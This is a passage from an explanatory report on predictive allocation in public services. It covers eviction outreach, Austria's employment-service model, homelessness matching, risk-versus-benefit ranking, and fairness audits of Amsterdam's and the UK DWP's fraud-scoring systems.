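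Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, built a general model of this choice. An agency can pay for predictions and then help the worst-off individuals, or it can skip the predictions and help people in the worst-off areas. In the simplest version, areas range evenly from poor to rich, predictions are perfect once paid for, and everyone in a chosen area gets help. Let h be the average share of people in an area who are already doing well and would gain little. Let g, between 0 and 1, measure how much areas differ, and let s be the share of the population that the budget could serve if prediction were free. Choosing areas is sure to do at least as well if prediction uses up a share of the budget of at least

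h × [1 − g × (1 − s)]

If 30% of people are doing well and the budget could serve 10% of the population, that share is 25% when areas are fairly similar (g = 0.2) and 8% when they differ a lot (g = 0.8). When inequality between areas is high, living in a poor area is a good sign that someone is poor, so individual predictions add less.

Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with household incomes in US school districts. They assumed that prediction would take 20% of the budget and that local administrators could exclude the best-off 30% of pupils from help. Choosing districts did better in greater Los Angeles and New York State, where districts are very unequal, but choosing individuals did better in Utah. These results depend heavily on both assumptions. An agency that already holds the data may spend far less than 20% on prediction, and administrators who can identify the best-off 30%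 are already doing some individual targeting.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) makes the second of these objections and studies a case where individual targeting worked better. Outreach workers in and around St. Louis go door to door telling tenants about help that could prevent an eviction. They can visit every rental building in the worst-affected neighbourhoods, or they can travel further to visit only the buildings a model flags as high risk. The researchers had risk scores for 26,770 buildings and court records of who was later evicted.

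The comparison was based on the assumptions that a visit would cut the chance of an eviction by 30% and that travelling to another neighbourhood would cost three times as much as travelling to another building nearby. A budget large enough to cover three neighbourhoods in St. Louis County would prevent 67 evictions if spent on visiting only flagged buildings, compared with 12 if spent on visiting every building. Targeting flagged buildings stopped being clearly better only when the budget was low, travel between neighbourhoods cost 50 times as much as travel within them, and workers had to visit the riskiest buildings first.

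Evictions are rare, which explains much of the gap. In the county, about 25% of flagged buildings had an eviction in the three months studied, compared with 0.5% of the rest, so a visit to a flagged building was nearly 50 times as likely to reach one with an eviction. High-risk buildings were also scattered across St. Louis's neighbourhoods rather than concentrated in a few, even though the city is one of the most segregated in the United States.

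However, the figure of 67 prevented evictions comes from a simulation, and the effect of a visit is a guess. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the model, though the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if that cost were substantial. Before paying for a model, an agency choosing between the two approaches should use past records to check how much risk varies between areas and how much it varies within them.

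Better predictions also take time. An agency that observes people for longer will predict their outcomes better, but according to *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), its ranking of them can get worse on average while it waits, and the agency may end up doing less good.

### Who is found

V measures the share of people in need whom the agency finds, but not which groups they come from. If 100 of the 200 jobseekers in need are women and 100 are men, a V of 44% could mean that the agency found 44 of each, or 70 men and 17 women.

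Wisconsin's scores differed by race in a way that V could not reveal. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35% and non-white pupils around 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped these white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out. The scores were more accurate for non-white pupils, so a comparison of average errors would have suggested that the system served them better.

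Adding places and improving predictions can affect groups very differently. Suppose half of the 1,000 jobseekers are in group A and half in group B, with the same distribution of outcomes in both. The model has an R² of 0.25 for group A but only 0.05 for group B, because the agency has poor data on group B. Predictions for group B bunch around the average, so few of its members rank near the bottom. The agency could add 100 places, or collect enough data to predict outcomes as well for group B as for group A, which would also raise R² by ten points on average.

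| | Recall in group A | Recall in group B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 57% | 17% | 37% |
| 100 more places | 66% | 33% | 49% |
| Equally good predictions for both | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The extra places are the better option by V, and both groups gain from them, but a person in need in group A remains twice as likely to be found as one in group B. Better data for group B remove the gap, but group A loses places because the total stays the same. The German simulation could not have shown this kind of effect because it reduced everyone's errors equally, though its authors suggest adjusting errors separately for groups such as rural residents. An agency that uses the prediction-access ratio should calculate V for each group before and after each option, so that it can see whom each option reaches. It might still choose the extra places.

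## Helping the worst-off or those who would gain most

Recall and precision measure how well an agency finds the people most at risk, but not how much its service helps them. The treatment effect is the difference the service makes to a person's outcome. It can be small for someone at very high risk and large for someone at moderate risk. An agency with too few places therefore has to decide whether to rank people by risk or by treatment effect.

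### Four people and two places

Suppose four tenants may lose their homes, and a county can give rental aid to two of them.

| | Chance of homelessness without aid | Chance with aid | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Carol | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Dan | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

If the county ranks tenants by risk, it helps Anna and Ben and prevents 0.35 cases of homelessness on average. If it ranks them by treatment effect, it helps Ben and Carol and prevents 0.55. In symbols, the effect for a person with traits x is

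τ(x) = E[Y(0) | x] − E[Y(1) | x]

where Y(0) is the outcome without help and Y(1) the outcome with it. A risk score estimates only the first term.

Ben gets a place either way, so the choice is between Anna and Carol. Someone who wants the greatest total benefit counts every percentage point equally and chooses Carol.

A second principle gives priority to the worse-off by counting a benefit for more when the person receiving it is in a worse position. Carol would gain five times as much as Anna, so Anna gets the place only if her gains have more than five times the weight of Carol's. If the weight is proportional to the square of a person's risk, Anna's weight is 3.2 times Carol's and Carol still gets the place. If it is proportional to the cube, Anna's weight is 5.8 times Carol's and Anna gets the place. The principle therefore can't decide between them until someone specifies how strong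 the priority is.

Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks policies by how well the worst-off person fares. Anna is the worst-off whatever the county does, so under maximin it has to help her, even though she gains only five points. Maximin doesn't settle who gets the second place, but a common extension applies the same test to the next worst-off person, which gives the place to Ben. A county that thinks everyone should have an equal chance would draw lots, which would prevent 0.31 cases on average, only slightly fewer than ranking by risk.

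Ranking by risk gives the same answer as maximin here, but it is a different principle. If aid made no difference to Anna, none of the first three principles would give the county a reason to choose her, yet she would still be top of a list ranked by risk. An agency that uses such a list is assuming either that its service works for the people at the top or that people in great need have a claim to help even if it won't change the recorded outcome. The second assumption is plausible for a shelter bed, which is worth having tonight whatever happens next year, but much less so for a training course.

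### When risk is a good guide to benefit

A service's effect on a person can be written as τ = c × r, where r is the person's risk and c is the share of that risk the service removes. If c is the same for everyone, ranking people by risk and ranking them by benefit give the same order. For example, the St. Louis eviction simulation assumed that a visit cuts any tenant's chance of eviction by 30%. If the service instead lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points, everyone benefits equally, so the agency can favour the worst-off without reducing the total benefit.

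Ranking people by risk gives a different order from ranking them by how much they would gain from aid when the share of risk that aid removes (c) falls faster than risk (r) rises. For example, Anna's risk is 1.8 times Carol's, but aid removes half of Carol's risk and less than 6% of Anna's.

A service also can't remove more risk than a person has, which makes risk a better guide to who would gain most when the outcome is rare. In St. Louis County, flagged buildings were nearly 50 times as likely as others to have an eviction. Visiting the other buildings first would prevent more evictions only if each visit there removed a roughly 50 times larger share of the risk. Jobseekers' risks are much closer together. If a course removes 10% of the risk for someone with a 70% chance of long unemployment and 20% for someone with a 40% chance, the lower-risk person gains more, with a reduction of 8 percentage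 points compared with 7.

### Austria's three groups

The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, planned its support on the theory that programmes do little for people with very poor prospects. It began developing its predictive model in 2016, according to a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The AMS piloted the model briefly in autumn 2018 but never put it into live use, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023).

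The model made two predictions about each jobseeker, one short-term and one long-term. Achterhold and colleagues give the rules:

| Group | Predicted chances | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% for 90 days' work in the next seven months | Little, since these people should find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the service's programmes |
| Low | Below 25% for 180 days' work in the next two years | Referral to an outside provider |

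There was an exception for young people. AMS guidance for staff put anyone under 25 with low chances in the middle group.

The model's inputs included gender, age, citizenship, education, health impairment, occupation, the regional labour market and past employment. The service released a simplified version of the model, a logistic regression with negative coefficients for women, older people, citizens of non-EU countries and people with a health impairment. Care duties, such as looking after children, counted only for women, according to the list of inputs in *Information That Matters* (2024).

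A coefficient of β multiplies a person's predicted odds of finding work by e^β. For example, a hypothetical coefficient of −0.5 multiplies the odds by about 0.61. This lowers a 70% chance to 59%, so the person moves from the high group to the middle one and gets more support. It lowers a 30% chance to 21% and, if that is the long-term prediction, the person moves to the low group and loses support.

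The disputed coefficients came from the short-term model, which only separated the high group from the middle one. On their own, they would have moved some women from the high group to the middle one, where they would get more help, but the critics' objection was about the low group. The same traits may well have lowered the long-term predictions too, but that can't be inferred from the short-term coefficients.

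Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults and applied it to their sample from Vienna. Only half of the people it rated as having high chances found enough work, compared with 73% in the service's documentation. But by these figures it gave only about 20 people in the test set that rating, so the 50% is a rough estimate. The rebuilt version was more likely to overrate women's chances than men's, as was the logistic regression tested on the same sample.

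The service defended the system as a way to intervene faster and get more people into work. Advisers would still make the decision. They had to discuss the result with the jobseeker and record any disagreement, and they might learn things in conversation that the model did not include, such as addiction, debts and housing problems. The service could also point to its legal duty to use money economically. However, the same statute requires it to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment, so the law contains both principles.

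The theory is about treatment effects, but the model predicted only employment. A 20% chance of finding work doesn't show whether a course would raise it to 22% or 45%. The referral might have been sensible for someone whose main problem was debt or addiction, if the outside provider was better at dealing with it. To justify the rule, the service needed estimates of how much each kind of support helped each group.

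The courts dealt with a different question, whether the system complied with data protection law. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, when advisers nationwide were due to start using it, unless the service could show a suitable legal basis. The authority also doubted that internal guidelines would stop advisers from relying on the score alone. A federal court lifted the ban that December, the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that judgment in 2023, and the federal court ruled for the service again in September 2025. The federal court relied on the advisers' power to override the result, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

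The service had already deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, losing most of its investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The case concerned data protection, so it did not settle whether people with the worst prospects should have received less.

### The same predictions under opposite policies

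German data show that the rule applied to the scores matters a lot. In *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, Kern and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict who would be unemployed for more than a year, then compared three policies. One supported the 10% of people at highest risk, another supported the top 25%, and the third followed Austria's approach by supporting the middle 50%.

Non-German jobseekers were less likely than Germans to qualify under the first two policies and considerably more likely under the third. The gap was largest for non-German men, while women and men overall had similar chances of qualifying. Yet Germans and non-Germans had fairly similar actual rates of long-term unemployment. Much of the gap arose because the models more often missed non-Germans who went on to be out of work for over a year.

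A likely reason, which the study didn't test, is that German records contain less information about people who have worked elsewhere. When a model has little information about someone, its prediction tends to be near the average. A policy aimed at people with mid-range predictions would then select many non-Germans because of missing information, whether or not they had the most to gain. In Flanders the errors were in the opposite direction, so an agency can't assume that another country's finding holds for its own records.

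Another drawback of targeting the middle was that jobseekers with similar traits received different decisions more often than under the high-risk policies. A middle band has two cutoffs where a small difference in score changes the result, and many people score close to one of them.

Kern and colleagues warn that the third policy may not benefit non-Germans, because programmes differ in how well they work and forced participation after a wrong assessment can be a burden. Kern and colleagues also cite a German law that says employment support should improve women's chances to remove existing disadvantages. A service bound by such a law must favour a group, and ranking people by risk or by effect will not reliably do that.

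### Matching homeless households to services

Homelessness agencies often offer several services and must decide who gets which. US federal policy prioritizes the most vulnerable people but measures agencies' success by how many people return to homelessness. Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler used records from one US metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014 to estimate each household's chance of returning within two years under each service, then worked out assignments that would reduce repeat homelessness.

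When capacity is fixed, this kind of reassignment leaves some households worse off. Suppose one household has a 30% chance of returning after intensive support and a 40% chance after a shelter stay, while for another the chances are 50% after intensive support and 55% after a shelter stay. If the second household currently has the intensive place, swapping the two prevents 0.05 returns on average. The first household's risk falls by ten percentage points, but the second household, which already had the higher risk, sees its risk rise by five.

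*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, by Tasfia Mashiat and colleagues, uses the same estimates for 3,375 households to examine which groups the actual assignments favoured. The three services were transitional housing, which lasts up to 24 months and includes intensive casework; rapid rehousing, which gives access to a rented home for about six months; and emergency shelter, which offers a bed for a month or two.

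| | Transitional housing is best | Rapid rehousing is best | Shelter is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households without children | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Households with children | 16% | 67% | 17% |

The choice of service also mattered more for households without children. On average, their chance of staying out of homelessness was seven percentage points higher under the best service than under the worst, compared with four points for households with children.

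Mashiat and colleagues compare groups by improvement, which is how much better a household does than under its worst option, and by regret, which is how much worse it does than under its best. For any household,

improvement + regret = best outcome − worst outcome

If households with and without children both improve by three points on average, those without children are still four points short of their best outcome, while those with children are one point short. Equal improvement therefore leaves the groups with unequal regret, meaning unequal shortfalls from their best outcomes, whenever one group could gain more than the other.

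In the real assignments, the group that did better on improvement sometimes did worse on regret. Households without children did 1.3 points better on improvement, but households with children did 1.6 points better on regret. Black men did 2 points better than white men on improvement but 0.9 points worse on regret. An official could truthfully report either result, and readers would reach opposite conclusions about who had been favoured depending on which one they saw.

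As with selection rates, the result can depend on whether groups are compared using differences or ratios. In one of the study's simulations, switching from differences to ratios reversed which group seemed to be favoured.

Maximising the total also favours groups whose outcomes vary more from person to person. In another simulation, where two groups had the same average outcomes, 65% of the more varied group received their best service, compared with 46% of the other. Most of the people who stood to gain an unusual amount were in the more varied group.

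These results depend on estimates from ordinary records, and caseworkers had reserved intensive housing for households with greater needs. If the caseworkers acted on facts missing from the database, the estimated effects could be wrong by more than the one or two points that separate the groups. As in Allegheny County, the records also miss people who become homeless again without using services.

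### What Los Angeles policymakers preferred

Los Angeles officials have considered a similar system. In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), Tang and colleagues note that the cutoffs and weights of the city's vulnerability questionnaire were not tied to data on how well services work. Their alternative assigns each person to a queue for permanent supportive housing, rapid rehousing or services alone, and aims to maximise the number who leave homelessness.

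For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston and colleagues showed 13 local policymakers two versions of a matching policy in interviews of about an hour. One gave each racial group permanent supportive housing at the same rate, and the other gave each group the same rate of successful exits from homelessness. Jo and colleagues had suggested in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) that a single policy is very unlikely to achieve both.

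A committee found that Black clients in the city received permanent supportive housing at rates at least equal to other groups' but returned to homelessness far more often. Equal access to the same housing would not close that gap. Closing it would require more places for Black clients or better support after they move in.

The policymakers disagreed on which version was better. One worried that a system built around outcomes would learn from a history in which some groups had received few resources, and was more comfortable with equal allocation. Another objected that not everyone needs permanent supportive housing, so equal rates could be the wrong goal. Most liked the idea of such a tool if people stayed involved in the decisions. Only one viewed it negatively after the interview, the same number as before.

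Interviewees mainly doubted the data. They described missing updates, answers inflated to get clients housed, and almost no follow-up once someone had a home. Without follow-up, an agency can't tell which placements worked, the information a system based on treatment effects needs most. Inflated answers are also a problem for a ranking by vulnerability, but an agency can produce that ranking without knowing what happened to earlier clients.

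### Whether efficiency and equity conflict

Equity and efficiency can improve together when the existing system falls short on both, although people often describe the choice between need and effect as a conflict between them. In Los Angeles, both versions of the new policy were projected to help about 300 more people leave homelessness than the historical assignments, an increase of 2%, while also making allocation or outcomes equal across racial groups. The projection assumes that staff follow every recommendation, and it doesn't show how many more people a policy without an equality requirement would have helped.

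The homelessness records also include a group for which both goals lead to the same choice. Households with a disability are generally more vulnerable, and the choice of service made a bigger difference to them than to other households. An agency that wanted only to reduce returns to homelessness would have good reason to give many of them places in its intensive services.

The conflict is more serious for families. Mashiat and colleagues conclude that prioritising households without children for intensive services, to reduce homelessness overall, would disproportionately keep families from the service that suits them best. Matching families to their best service first would not reduce the total. An agency has to choose between these goals, although more rapid rehousing places would ease the choice because rapid rehousing suits most families best.

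Helping the worst-off conflicts with helping those who would gain most in some programmes and for some groups, and an agency should have to demonstrate this conflict before using it to justify giving the worst-off less. Austria's employment service never did. Where the people at highest risk do gain little, the agency should also ask whether it is offering them the wrong service. Achterhold and colleagues cite work by Körtner and Bach (2023) on assigning jobseekers to the programmes that work best while accounting for their unequal starting chances. This approach avoids treating support as one thing that everybody needs more or less of.

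### Learning what works while serving people in need

Agencies mostly rank by risk because risk is easier to estimate. Wilder and Welle (2024) point out in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* that a risk model can often be trained on existing records, whereas agencies often lack a precise estimate of even a service's average effect. Ranking by risk then keeps them from learning that effect, because if everyone above the cutoff gets help and nobody below it does, the agency never sees how high-risk people would have fared without the service or how much it would have helped lower-risk people.

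A randomised trial would supply the evidence, but the agency would sometimes have to refuse people it believes are in greater need. Allegheny County faced this problem when it planned its trial of rental aid. Wilder and Welle study how to balance gathering evidence with helping those in greatest need, and a simple example shows that an agency can pursue both.

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places. Half have a 60% risk of becoming homeless and half have a 20% risk. If each person in a group has probability p of getting a place, the variance of the estimated effect of help in that group is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], assuming that outcomes are equally variable with and without help. The estimate is most precise under an even lottery, where p is 1/2 in both groups. Strict ranking by risk gives a place to everyone in the high-risk group and no one in the other, so neither group has both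 helped and unhelped people to compare, and the effect can't be estimated.

| Chance of a place, higher and lower risk | People in need reached | Applicants required for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 60 | No estimate possible |
| 85% and 15% | 54 | 2.0 times as many as the lottery |
| 70% and 30% | 48 | 1.2 times as many |
| 50% and 50% | 40 | Same as the lottery |

The second row keeps 90% of the reach of strict ranking, but 15 high-risk people lose a place they would otherwise have had. That is hard to defend if the agency already has good evidence that the service works for them, and much easier if the agency is guessing that it does.

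The agency would also need data from more than one intake. With a single intake of this size, the estimated effect for high-risk people would have a margin of error of about 27 points either way, too wide to tell whether they are more like Anna, who gains 5 points, or Ben, who gains 30. After ten intakes, the margin would be about nine points, which is narrow enough to tell.

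## Fraud and error checks as a barrier to benefits

When an agency scores claims for fraud or error, staff examine the claims with the highest scores. A check can leave an eligible claimant with less money and worse health, and some people will stop claiming. Agencies often defend these systems by pointing out that a person makes every decision, which stops a machine from refusing anyone but doesn't prevent these harms.

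### What a check does to an eligible claimant

Delay is the mildest harm these checks cause, and it matters most to people waiting for a first payment with no savings. Demands for evidence are more intrusive. Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

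Agencies sometimes stop payments before they investigate. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that the UK tax authority wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because its data falsely showed that they had emigrated. This was a data check rather than a risk score, but families lose their payments either way.

Repeated checks can do harm even if each one is routine. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old in Bristol who receives Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviewed her claim for 11 months and told her to repay nearly £2,000. An independent examiner found that DWP had wrongly advised her about her service charges. DWP is supposed to leave six months between reviews, but it twice started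 a new one sooner, despite her doctor's warning that she was a suicide risk. It has since apologised and promised no more reviews. It isn't clear whether a model helped select her for review.

Other people give up. Let f be the share of a group's eligible claimants whom the system wrongly selects, and g the share of those who then abandon their claim. The share of eligible people who lose the benefit this way is

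loss = f × g

Suppose a model wrongly selects 20% of eligible people in group A and 10% in group B for a fraud or error check. More people in group A struggle with official letters, so one in ten of those selected gives up, compared with one in twenty in group B. As a result, 2% of eligible people in group A and 0.5% in group B lose access to benefits without any official refusing them. The twofold gap in wrongful selection has become a fourfold gap in lost access.

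An agency can easily miss these losses because an abandoned claim saves it money. If staff record the claim as an error they caught, the next model trained on their records will be more likely to flag similar people for checks.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to avoid such harms. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator, a task staff had previously done by hand. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. Officials hired consultants and asked a council of welfare recipients for its views. The council sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

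The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed so that staff can see how each input affects a score. It used 15 inputs, none of which recorded gender, ethnicity or another protected trait, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from past investigations, in which staff had labelled each application as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' applications, the model would have learned to do the same. The model also learned nothing from applications that nobody had investigated.

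Lighthouse Reports published the first model's error rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The counts below follow from those rates.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled as worth investigating | 597 | 470 |
| Flagged by the model | 530 (53.0%) | 346 (34.6%) |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

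The model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a sound application if it came from a non-Dutch person. But among the applications it flagged, those from Dutch people were more often sound. Both results are possible because staff had labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, and groups with different base rates can't match on every measure. Those base rates depend on staff judgement, so they may partly reflect the bias the city was trying to detect.

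The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. The city reasoned that a groundless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that a measure of efficiency rather than of the impact on vulnerable groups.

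This concern was sensible, but the measure is flawed. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group's applications that are sound, so it makes a model look less harmful to groups with many faulty applications. If the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of sound applications from non-Dutch people (137 of 403), compared with 26% from Dutch people. Equalising false positive rates would have better protected non-Dutch people whose applications were sound.

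The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. In the manual process, by contrast, staff wrongly investigated women more often than men and appeared to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

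To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records. It gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities that were worth investigating, and to sound applications from everyone else. The false positive share became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that gap also widened.

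From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations mostly increased in number but were barely more likely to find a problem than under the manual process. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' companion article dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

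### Why Smart Check failed

The cutoff probably caused the excess investigations. More than half of the training records were labeled "investigation worthy", while the manual process had flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training records and 7% of real applications are worth investigating, and applications of each kind otherwise look the same in both sets, then an application that scores 0.56 has about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To flag only applications with at least a 50% chance, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.93.

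The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a higher cutoff would not necessarily have fixed it. The reweighting removed the link between nationality and suspicion in the old investigation records. If that link was weaker among ordinary applicants, the reweighting may have overcorrected, making the model too lenient towards one group and too strict towards the other. This alone doesn't explain why the corrected model had looked balanced in the city's tests.

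The applicants, or the way staff judged them, could also have changed between the tests and the pilot. Chance is another possible explanation, especially for the gap between women and men. If the pilot produced only about 100 wrong flags for each sex, a difference of 22% would not be surprising. Lighthouse Reports considers the cause of the decline in performance difficult to identify. The model completely replaced the manual process during the pilot, so nobody knows whether caseworkers would have shown the same pattern that summer.

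The audit has limits too. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran tests the journalists had designed and returned totals. The city could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test sets. Its figures for the reweighted model also differ from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the results largely match the city's internal reports.

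Some participants and experts concluded that developers need better methods, while others concluded that this use of AI is incompatible with human rights. The pilot can't resolve this disagreement, because a badly set cutoff would have made even a fair model fail. It shows that passing a fairness test on old applications is weak evidence that a model will treat new ones fairly. Amsterdam learned this because it measured the results and was willing to stop.

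### The UK's model for benefit advances

DWP uses a fraud model on a much larger scale. People who claim Universal Credit can request an advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. The model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and an employee reviews the high-risk requests and approves or declines them. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of requests at almost a million a year.

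DWP previously required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, according to its official record of the system, the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Targeted checks are therefore probably less of a burden for most people, but their fairness depends on who still faces them.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) analysed the fairness of its AI fraud detection system in February 2024 and released the analysis only after a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes. DWP had redacted the details, so readers couldn't tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse. It had not analysed race or sex.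 The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, mainly because a person always makes the decision. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, accused it of a "hurt first, fix later" approach.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July, is a fuller assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It measures how likely the model is to refer a request and how likely a referral is to be correct, meaning that the employee then refuses payment. Each figure below is a ratio to the comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely.

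| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they make up only 0.1% of the data and are an unusual group.)

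DWP argues that disparities are to be expected because fraud is not evenly spread across types of claim and fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. It treats a result as good if both measures move in the same direction. By that standard, it was satisfied with the results for young people, couples and people with an illness, but not with those for people over 45 or non-UK nationals. It concluded that there were "minimal concerns" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it.

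The department also points to its safeguards. Employees don't see the risk score and don't know that the model made the referral. They also receive some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so that they don't assume every case is suspect. If an employee declines a request, the person can apply again. The median delay was one day for high-risk requests that an employee approved.

These protections are better than those in many systems, though a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the delay figure covers only people whom staff eventually paid. The standard for a good result is weaker. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but couples' referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. DWP counts this as consistent because both ratios of couples to single people are below 1.

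Neither measure shows how often the model refers honest people. The ratios allow a partial answer. If q is the share of referrals that are correct in the comparison group, and a and c are the two ratios in the table, the ratio of wrongly referred requests, as a share of all requests in each group, is

a × (1 − cq) / (1 − q)

Non-UK nationals are wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and people aged 55–65 at least 2.80 times as often as their comparison group, whatever share of the comparison group's referrals is correct. By Amsterdam's criterion, both gaps are far larger than the 30% gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants that worried the city. The result for couples depends on that share. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals are correct, couples are wrongly referred more often than single people, even though the model refers them less often.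 DWP published only the ratios, so outsiders can't tell whether this is the case.

Age is the only trait protected by UK equality law that the 2025 assessment covers. DWP uses its equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of the people in an analysis have answered it, and too few of those referred had done so. DWP therefore has no measure of whether the model treats ethnic groups, women or disabled people differently.

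The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was more reassured. Its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but Amsterdam's first model didn't use a protected trait either. When the IMA closed the matter in August 2026, it still relied on the July 2025 assessment, although DWP had promised more than a year earlier to retrain the model and analyse it again.

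How much unfairness is acceptable also depends on what the model achieves. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The department receives almost a million requests a year, so this is roughly one in 400. Schofield adds that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud. But it is harder to justify referring some groups more than twice as often as others if the model itself contributes little. The department sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

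### From advances to reviews of existing claims

DWP also checks people who already receive Universal Credit. It set up the Targeted Case Review in 2022, and by March 2025 staff had reviewed more than a million claims, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). DWP aims for the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. A review can also reveal that DWP is paying someone too little, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* points out.

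Most people whose benefit claims are reviewed have nothing to correct. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had expected. Big Brother Watch says DWP expects to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. At the same rate, about 1.6 million of them would have correct claims. One man told the group that the demands for evidence had put him under "psychological strain" and that the lack of explanation made it worse.

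Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme. They conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. The interviews can identify problems in reviews, but the sample is too small to estimate how common those problems are.

*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged. If only 20% of reviews find an error, a better model could avoid many of the reviews that find nothing. It could also concentrate reviews on fewer groups, whose members would then be reviewed repeatedly.

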